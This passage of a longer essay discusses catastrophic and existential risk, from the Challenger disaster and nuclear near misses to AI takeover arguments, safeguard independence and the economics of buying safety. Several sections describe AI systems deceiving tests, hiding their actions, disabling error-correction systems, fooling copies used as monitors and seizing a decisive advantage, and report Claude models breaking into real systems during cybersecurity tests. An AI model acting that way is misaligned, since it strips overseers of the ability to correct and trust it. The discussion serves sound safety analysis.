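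NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Its managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while many of its engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights. Managers could have learned from that damage, but because those shuttles had come home, they took it as evidence of safety and came to see it as acceptable.

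The night before *Challenger* exploded, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that the seals might fail in the cold. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the case to argue that people should take a warning seriously even when it is unlikely to be right, if the disaster would be bad enough. This argument is open to Robin Hanson's worry that extreme scenarios can justify almost any policy. But most such scenarios have no plausible mechanism, and Ord and colleagues note that *not* dropping a pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it. The *Challenger* engineers had a plausible mechanism and damaged seals as evidence.

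### Near misses

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the air was hot and foul. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be travelling on that boat and helped calm him down. Other veterans dispute parts of Orlov's account.

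On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning center, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about half sure. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

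The world probably wasn't as close to nuclear war in either case as people often suggest when they say one man saved it. Petrov couldn't launch anything, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack. A nuclear torpedo fired at a warship might not have led to all-out war either. In both cases several more things still had to go wrong, which is how safeguards are supposed to work.

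But luck mattered too, and a safeguard is much less reliable when it depends on who is on duty. Arkhipov might have been on another submarine. Petrov believed that colleagues with purely military training would have passed the warning on as real.

We can't judge how reliable the safeguards were from the good outcomes alone. If ten such incidents each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten was about 60%. Someone who looked only at the result could easily conclude that the system was sound. People can learn from near misses only if they hear about them. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's false alarm secret, and Orlov's account of B-59 became widely known only in 2002, forty years after the event.

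### Accidents in complex systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however careful the operators are. Complexity allows small failures to combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in.

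Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The main supply of cooling water failed, and the backup supply couldn't help at first because someone had left its valves closed. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but didn't close again. The operators thought it was shut, but the light they relied on in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They also believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling even though the reactor was losing water. None of these faults alone would have caused a disaster.

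Each safeguard added to prevent accidents also makes the system more complex. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. In a complex system, the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening, but in a tightly coupled one everyone has to follow the same procedure at once. He didn't think any organization could do both well, and he recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

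Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that seemed to manage such a danger. On an aircraft carrier, officers normally follow a strict hierarchy, but when planes are landing even a junior sailor can stop the operation. The crews train constantly, check each other's work and report their own mistakes. The researchers found similar habits in air traffic control.

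The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected to find an unusually reliable organization but found a long series of dangerous incidents. Two days before the confrontation over B-59, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The incident would not have happened without the sabotage alarm, which was itself a safety device.

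The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory explains very few accidents, not even Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open at another plant of the same type in 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake about the water. Engineers at the manufacturer had asked for new instructions to all such plants, but the company hadn't sent them in time. Hopkins thinks the meltdown was an ordinary management failure that good management could have prevented. He also complains that nobody has a clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so a researcher can decide after an accident that the system must have had too much of both.

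Hopkins is right that many "inevitable" accidents had warnings. Commercial aviation is complex and fairly tightly coupled, yet it has become very safe. Perrow's claim is also weaker than it sounds, since an accident can be inevitable in the long run and still happen only once in ten thousand years.

But the successes of aviation and aircraft carriers depend on practice. A carrier's crew may land a hundred planes in a day and see plenty of small errors. Nobody can practice a nuclear war or the release of a new pathogen in that way. Organizations that manage these dangers can copy the carrier crews' habits, but they don't have thousands of landings from which to learn whether those habits work.

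### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AI will be a danger that allows no second attempt. He expects people will eventually build AI that could kill everyone if it tried. Whatever they have done to stop it from trying must then work on the "first critical try", the first time a failure would be irreversible. He made this argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster and returned to it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

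The essay compares superintelligence with a space probe, which nobody can repair by hand after launch. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to receive new software on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, so the engineers could not undo the mistake. Yudkowsky argues that a system for correcting errors can fail too. A superintelligent AI might also disable such a system on purpose.

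He thinks testing can't remove the problem, because a safe test always differs from the real situation at least in being safe. You can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, since an intelligent thief would repay the loan. Similarly, an AI too weak to take over has a good reason to behave well whatever its goals. People most need to know how it would behave if it could take over, and they can't test that safely.

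The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered the 2022 version. He accepts that people must get the critical try right but expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" before then. Alignment means getting an AI to want what its makers intend. He also complained that Yudkowsky often slides from "you have to get it right the first time" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". Samuel Marks, another researcher, suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give people a chance to study the problem.

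Yudkowsky thinks experiments won't teach people enough, though he denies ever having said that they teach nothing. The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will apply to strong ones. Suppose a new AI has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw, and that tests catch 90% of the flaws that weaker systems also show. If all the flaws show up early, 2% of such AIs will pass the tests with a fatal flaw. If half the flaws appear only in systems strong enough to take over, 11% will. These numbers are invented, but research could help narrow down the real ones, for example by checking how often a method that works on one generation of models fails on the next.

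In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith tries to separate the parts of the argument. He points out that nobody can learn from dying of poisoned water, but people still drink from new bottles because poison is so unlikely. Needing to succeed the first time is frightening only if failure is fairly likely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the Moon, after practicing in safer but similar enough conditions.

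Some of Yudkowsky's own examples support the view that we can't judge how likely a side is to succeed just from its having only one chance. He describes how France spent a decade preparing the Maginot Line and fell in 1940 when the German army came through the Ardennes forest. France couldn't go back and fortify the Ardennes, but Germany was also gambling on a single campaign, and it won.

Carlsmith also asks whether the critical moment has to come at all. It comes when AI systems first have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried, and he distinguishes four ways in which that might happen:

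| Kind of advantage | What AI systems could do | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from any other | Plausibly avoidable if people and their defenses stay strong enough compared with any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together, and would be able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to keep the others in check |
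| Short-term correlation | Many AIs could disempower people by seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them wouldn't be enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs could do the same over a long period | Easier than the short-term case, because people have more time to notice and respond |

He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has such an advantage, but he expects that some group of AI systems will eventually have one if AI development continues unabated. So his reply leaves much of Yudkowsky's concern unanswered, though it gives people a reason to delay that moment and learn as much as possible before then.

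Succeeding on the first critical try wouldn't end the danger either. Each more powerful system would be a new try, and humanity's long-run chances would depend on whether the risk falls quickly enough from one try to the next for the total to stay finite.

### What a proof can guarantee

If testing can't settle whether a program is safe, people might hope to prove that it is before they run it. Mathematicians have proved a narrower result than some writers claim when they say that mathematics rules out such a proof.

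If a checker could always correctly determine whether any program would ever do harm, it could also determine whether a program ever finishes. When a harmful instruction is added to the end of a program that only does sums, the new program does harm only if the sums finish, so checking it for harm would reveal whether they do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so no such checker can exist. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every nontrivial question about what a program computes. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021).

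These results rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but they don't show that any particular program is impossible to check. A checker can be designed to return "unknown" for some programs, and people can refuse to run any program it doesn't approve. They can also make programs easier to check, for example by limiting how long each part may run. The theorems apply to spreadsheets as much as to superintelligence, so they are no special reason to fear AI.

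Engineers have checked some useful software in this way. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification says. The work took around 20 person-years. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions had certain safety properties. Each network had about 300 artificial neurons, which is tiny compared with a modern language model.

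Size is one obstacle, and specification is another. The team behind seL4 could write down what an operating system should do, but nobody has written a precise definition of "does no harm" that covers everything an AI might do in the world. A proof also depends on its assumptions. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works properly, and it wouldn't reveal an error in the specification. Yudkowsky himself says that mathematics can't prove an AI safe and he never expected it to.

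A more realistic aim is to prove properties of the software around an AI. A proof that a program can't reach the internet except through one monitored channel would still help if the AI inside turned out to be dangerous. But it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading the person who watches the channel.

### What outside reviewers can say now

Four recent incidents show how AI companies learn from survivable failures. During cybersecurity tests, models from Anthropic's Claude series broke into the real systems of other organizations. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet.

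Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the four incidents. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them in July. That search missed the fourth, which had happened in January. Staff found it in August while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

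The damage was limited, so the company could investigate, notify the victims and search again. That supports Christiano's view. But one incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and staff came across it partly because outsiders had asked for records. An AI that tried to hide what it had done would presumably be harder to catch.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Among other things, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behavior. The company also lists ways it might be wrong. Abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

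METR's reviewers examined this argument in October, and their best guess was that the risk was indeed low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

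The formula for flawed arguments helps explain how the reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning. They thought the argument that the models are well aligned might easily be flawed. But a flaw would probably not lead to catastrophe yet, because the models aren't capable enough. As models become more capable, that protection will weaken, and an argument of the same quality will leave a much higher risk.

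The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but readers were shown less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

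In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. If people can't agree on whether a warning threshold has been crossed, they may not respond in time.

A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The change from "very low" to "low" is hard to interpret because the two reports define the danger somewhat differently and there is no agreed way to measure it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.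 Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests.

These reviews are reasonable evidence that the models of July 2026 weren't about to cause a catastrophe, but they give little reason to think anyone could offer the same assurance about much more capable models.

### How many failures does a catastrophe take?

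One irreversible catastrophe is enough to end humanity's prospects, but a single mistake doesn't have to lead to one. Engineers try to prevent this through defense in depth, which means placing several safeguards between a mistake and a disaster. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three will fail together only once in a million times, so fallible people can build a system far more reliable than any of its parts.

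The calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw that defeats all three at once. The chance of disaster rises about a thousandfold, to about 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth safeguard makes almost no difference if the same event or flaw would defeat it too. If a hundred dangerous situations arise in a century, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is about 0.01% with independent safeguards and almost 10% with the shared weakness.

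The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had this kind of weakness. It had plenty of emergency generators, but most stood in low-lying parts of the plant, where a single wave could flood them. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power, and the generators started as planned. The tsunami that followed flooded nearly all of them.

Safeguards against an intelligent opponent are even less likely to fail independently than safeguards against a natural hazard, because a terrorist or a hostile AI would look for a weakness they share. If a company uses copies of one AI model to watch each other, a trick that fools one copy may well fool all of them. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But if the second fails half the time when the first has failed, and the third fails half the time when both have failed, all three fail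 together once in 400 times.

Adding more safeguards of the same kind is therefore less useful than finding ones that would fail for different reasons. For AI, these might include a monitor built by another company, a physical limit on what the system can reach, and people who can shut it down without relying on its own reports. Nobody can be sure of having found every weakness the safeguards share, so a claimed risk of one in a million deserves suspicion even when each safeguard has passed its tests.

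A catastrophe might also come from a long series of failures that are each survivable. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture "decisive" because a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms from AI slowly weaken society until a fairly modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. These harms might include false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses.

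In this case, people would survive nearly all of their mistakes and have thousands of chances to correct them. The danger is that they might not use those chances, because each harm seems too small to justify a large response, or because the harms weaken the courts, newspapers and elections through which people usually correct mistakes.

The outcome then depends on whether damage builds up faster than people repair it. If a society loses 5% of its original strength each year and recovers 3%, it will have lost 80% after 40 years, though no single year looks disastrous. If it learns to recover 5%, the decline stops. An optimist can point out that many societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics that did much more damage than any AI system has done so far.

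Kasirzadeh argues that accumulative catastrophe is a serious possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is or say where the critical thresholds lie. It is also unclear why the final collapse would be permanent. Rome's fall was gradual and had many causes, but people elsewhere carried on, and Europe eventually recovered. An accumulative collapse would be existential only if the damage were worldwide and either destroyed people's ability to rebuild or left them under a power they could never remove.

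## Whether richer societies buy enough safety

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought a society's best protection against its mistakes was the ability to recover from them. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) from resilience (coping with harm and recovering from it). Anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong. Resilience depends on resources such as money, skills and spare hospital beds, which help with almost any danger, including those nobody predicted.

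Wildavsky argued that richer societies are safer for this reason, and that requiring proof of safety before trying anything can make people less safe. He compared the problem to jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall. Two earthquakes in early 2010 show how wealth can protect people. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti, while one in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 500. Haiti's was shallower and closer to the capital, but Chile also had strict building codes and could afford to follow them.

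Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. Existential risk is a poor fit for both anticipation and resilience, because people may be unable to predict the danger and nobody may be left to recover from it. Resilience can still stop a smaller disaster from becoming existential. But if a disaster is existential from the start, wealth helps only if people have already spent it on safety.

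### How risk could rise and then fall

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect richer societies to buy enough safety. It first considers a world with no safety policy, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Passing through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves the risk from that stage, so faster progress can't raise the total risk. If the danger eventually fades quickly enough, faster progress brings safety sooner; otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. It is also eventually certain if progress stops for good, because the hazard rate then stays constant.

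That argument gives no reason to think the danger will fade. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an imaginary planner who decides how much consumption everyone gives up for safety. The hazard rate is then:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- δ is the hazard rate per year.
- A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety.
- x is the share of A that they actually consume, between 0 and 1. They give up the rest, either by paying for protection or by banning risky products.
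- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the risk.
- α is how strongly risk rises with technology when x stays the same.
- β is how strongly risk falls when people consume a smaller share.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the whole gain, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption the same and put the whole gain into safety, x halves and so does the risk. This is possible only because β is larger than α. If it weren't, people could reduce the risk only by becoming poorer, and to survive indefinitely they would have to cut consumption toward zero.

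Whether richer societies choose to buy safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar to them halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. If γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. A rich person would then gain little from another car but lose a great deal by dying.

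While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing for safety, and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich enough for safety to be worth buying, the best policy keeps the hazard rate at:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

C is actual consumption, A × x, and V is the value the planner puts on humanity's future. The outcome depends on γ:

| Value of γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Total risk | Can humanity survive indefinitely? |
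|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level | Infinite | No |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | Infinite | No |
| Above 1 | Falls by a steady percentage each year | Finite | Yes |

Economists usually estimate that γ is above 1. In that case the risk rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises as a country industrializes and falls once its people can afford clean air. The risk can follow this curve even if the planner cares little about the distant future, but growth has to continue. The table assumes that technology grows by a constant percentage each year, and much slower growth could make the total risk infinite again.

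In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the present risk is about 0.1% a year. If the simulation starts in 1949, the risk peaks in about 2050 at a little under 0.2% a year. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. They chose some of these numbers to make the graph clear, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

The risk falls slowly after its peak and would still be about 0.04% a year three centuries later. Over 90% of the total risk from now on comes after the peak. Faster growth helps only a little. Jumping ten years ahead would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

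The danger may also come from inventing new technologies rather than from having them, as in Bostrom's urn. The safest choice is then to stop inventing. If inventions will continue anyway and each carries a fixed risk, going faster makes no difference without a safety policy. If running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, going faster makes things worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes speed more likely to help, but partly because they assume that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing wastewater for new viruses can do that, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

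In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it leads people to accept severe regulation sooner. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) leaves out this mechanism when it concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun."

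### When nobody chooses the best policy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of growth backfiring, in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable however fast technology grows. If technology grows roughly with the square root of time, the cumulative risk over all time is 2, which gives humanity about a 14% chance of survival. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and humanity is certain to die out.

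In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a reader quotes a broader objection that Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, made to an early version of the model. Shulman says that treating policy as one decision by the whole world assumes away "approximately all of the problem". A planner for all humanity would own no nuclear weapons because it would have nobody to fight. Real governments buy them because they fear being conquered, and may keep doing so however rich they become.

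Even without war, governments have a reason to spend too little on safety. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, explains in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that human survival is a global public good. If one country makes its laboratories safer, every country benefits, but only one pays. Future generations would benefit too, but they can't vote or contribute. Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters.

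A rough calculation with the simulation's numbers suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the world consists of 25 equal countries, each responsible for a twenty-fifth of the risk, and each government cares only about its own people. Each pays the full cost of its precautions but ignores 24/25 of the benefit. The risk still falls eventually, but only after peaking at about 2% a year around 2170, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 1%, rather than 65%.

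If one of the 25 countries never takes precautions, its share of the risk keeps growing with its technology, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, however careful the other 24 are. The others could pay the careless country to change, force it to, or protect themselves from the consequences, for example with vaccines. Wealth makes payments and vaccines more affordable, but somebody still has to agree to provide them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise identifies lack of coordination as something that could keep the curve from turning down.

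There is some evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. Health spending is weak evidence because health care mostly protects the person who gets it. Energy research is closer to the kind of spending the model depends on, since much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

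Money may also fail to buy safety in time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that has to keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit. In the main scenario, safety research has to cut the danger from the company's most advanced model by a factor of 57. This would take about 17 months even if the company devoted all of its computing power to the research. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, but the scenario allows only 30 before the company falls too far behind schedule. Nobody has measured how productive such research is.

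### How large a gamble growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses the same idea of diminishing returns to ask when people should stop using a technology that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his model, AI raises consumption by g a year and carries an annual extinction risk of δ. People should keep using it as long as the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, is below g/δ.

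For the average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, so the gamble is worth taking for a while. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and people should stop at once. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with consumption, so even at a 1% risk they should eventually stop:

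| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

Jones's risk figures are illustrative. The more robust result is that people with a high γ should refuse large gambles even for extraordinary wealth. If γ is 2, they should accept a one-time risk of at most about 7% in exchange for infinite consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the limit would rise to about 30%, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

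The assumption that makes rich people buy safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model therefore also makes them stop early in Jones's. Poorer people should accept a larger gamble because they have more to gain from growth, so rich and poor countries might disagree about when to stop. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk. But his model assumes that stopping is perfectly safe. If people already live with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, stopping is also risky, because it may delay the defenses against them.

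In a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that people will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The best share of income, s, satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

Here δ is the risk of extinction over the period of greatest danger, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. L is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes L about 180. With a 1% risk and an η of only 0.01, s is about 1.8%.

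Across many combinations of assumptions, the optimal spending to reduce the risk averages over 8% of GDP and is at least 1% in most cases. It can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. These estimates give no weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

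One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and measures people take mainly for other reasons. But even a hundred times that estimate would be only $10 billion. Unless Jones's assumptions are badly wrong, rich societies are buying far less safety than they should want for their own sake.

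### Why a high risk can make safety less valuable

David Thorstad argues that if a danger is going to last, reducing it is often worth no more when the danger is greater.

Suppose every century has the same risk, r, and the same value, v. People who survive this century can then expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one, worth v/r in total. Removing all of this century's risk raises their chance of getting that future by r, so the gain is r × v/r = v, the value of one century. The gain is the same whether r is 20% or one in a million, because a higher risk gives people more to remove but also shortens the future they can expect.

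Removing one percentage point of risk is worth less in a more dangerous world. If the risk is 1% per century, removing it for this century is worth a full century. If the risk is 20% per century, removing one point of it for this century is worth a twentieth of a century. Similarly, curing one disease may add little to the life of a patient who has several others.

Thorstad reexamines an estimate of what a $250 billion biosecurity program would achieve if it cut biological risk by 1% in every century. On the most favorable assumptions, the program would add a year of human life for as little as 12.5 cents, but that figure ignored every other danger. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to at least $50, and to at least $250 if the program lowers biological risk only in this century. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can add a year of life for about $100.

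The argument would fail if the present danger were temporary. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. The table shows what it would be worth to remove the whole of a 20% risk this century, measured in centuries like this one:

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | If the period lasts 1 century | If it lasts 20 centuries |
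|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 30 |

Making this century safer is worth thousands of centuries only if the risk falls soon and very far. If this is the first of 20 dangerous centuries, humanity would have only about a 1.4% chance of surviving the other 19 even if it survived this one.

### Whether the danger will pass

In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), Thorstad examines the reasons people give for expecting such a fall. One reason is that humanity will spread into space, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. But settlements that could survive without Earth are probably a long way off, and distance protects people better from an asteroid than from a hostile AI. Another reason is that people will become wiser as their power grows, but Thorstad sees little evidence that wisdom is growing fast enough to cut the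 risk by a factor of a thousand or more.

Thorstad also doubted the existential risk Kuznets curve. He objected that in Aschenbrenner's early draft the danger came from how much people produced and consumed, which suits climate change better than engineered viruses or AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids this criticism because its hazard rate depends directly on technology. That seems right, but the newer model still relies on good policy, and Thorstad's argument implies that policy failure is even more harmful. Reducing risk today is worth more when humanity is more likely to survive later risks. That likelihood falls from about 65% with a single planner to about 1% with 25 selfish countries, so the same reduction today would save only about a sixty-fifth as much of the long-run future.

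The simulation also shows that risk doesn't have to fall quickly. It declines over centuries, but starts low enough that humanity has a good chance of surviving. A long dangerous period destroys most of the value of present safety only if the total risk over that period is high.

Some people reply that it isn't strange to believe the danger is temporary. The natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870 per century, so anyone who puts the present risk at 1 in 6 already thinks it has risen enormously. It could change again. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes constant risk by default, but it doesn't show whether the risk will rise or fall next. The knowledge that raised the risk will still exist, and people will keep adding to it.

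Uncertainty helps the defenders more. If there is only a 1% chance that the risk will drop to 0.01% after this century, that possibility alone makes removing this century's risk worth about 20 centuries. Thorstad therefore has to show that the time of perils hypothesis is very unlikely, not just that nobody has proved it. But this reply multiplies a small probability by the value of an enormous future, so it may not persuade people who distrust that kind of reasoning.

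The case for safety doesn't depend on the distant future. A 20% risk of extinction this century would be a terrible threat to people alive today even if humanity had no chance of lasting another thousand years. Jones's estimates of how much to spend leave out future generations. Thorstad's argument is a strong objection to the claim that a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than almost anything else people could do, but a much weaker one to ordinary protection against a serious danger.

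Thorstad's argument also doesn't show that people can't reduce the risk, because Thorstad assumes a reduction and evaluates how much it is worth. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still believe that better laboratories would prevent most engineered pandemics. Conversely, the future could be immensely valuable even if nobody knew how to protect it.

Still, the value of reducing this century's risk depends on what people can do about later risks. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, which gives an expected future of four centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century, while halving it in every century raises the total to nine. Most of that gain comes from protection that lasts, such as an institution that outlives its founders or a defense that later generations can afford to maintain.

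## What protection would require and what it would cost

Lasting protection could come from police who stop attackers, a world authority that restrains governments, a halt to dangerous research, or defenses that make an attack much less harmful. These remedies address different failures, and each brings a danger of its own:

| Remedy | Failure it would prevent | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Universal surveillance and preventive policing | A small group uses an easily made weapon | A tyranny that nobody can overthrow |
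| Strong global governance | Governments fight a catastrophic war or refuse to cooperate | One bad government rules the whole world |
| Bans and moratoria | Researchers release or publish something catastrophic | Careful people stop and careless ones continue |
| Limits on the pace of AI | Companies build systems they can't control | Companies satisfy the measure but not its purpose |
| Faster work on defenses | A danger arrives before any protection | Defensive research teaches people how to attack |
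| Societal resilience | A survivable disaster becomes a collapse | Complacency about disasters that leave no survivors |

### Watching everyone

Bostrom arrives at surveillance largely by ruling out less intrusive defenses against a weapon that almost anyone could make. If governments censor a dangerous discovery, somebody else may rediscover it. They can't control materials that people already have at home the way they control plutonium. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

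David Deutsch hopes to change what dangerous people believe. Bostrom thinks this would help surprisingly little unless it reached nearly all of them. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization regardless of the consequences for themselves, might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be. Suppose each attacker would attack once, and the number of attacks needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between one and 100,000. Halving the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would then lower the chance of devastation only from about 78% to 72%.

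Changing motives looks more promising when only a few people or governments have the weapon. For example, a new biological technique might need special equipment for its first few years, and laboratories could use that time to screen their staff more closely.

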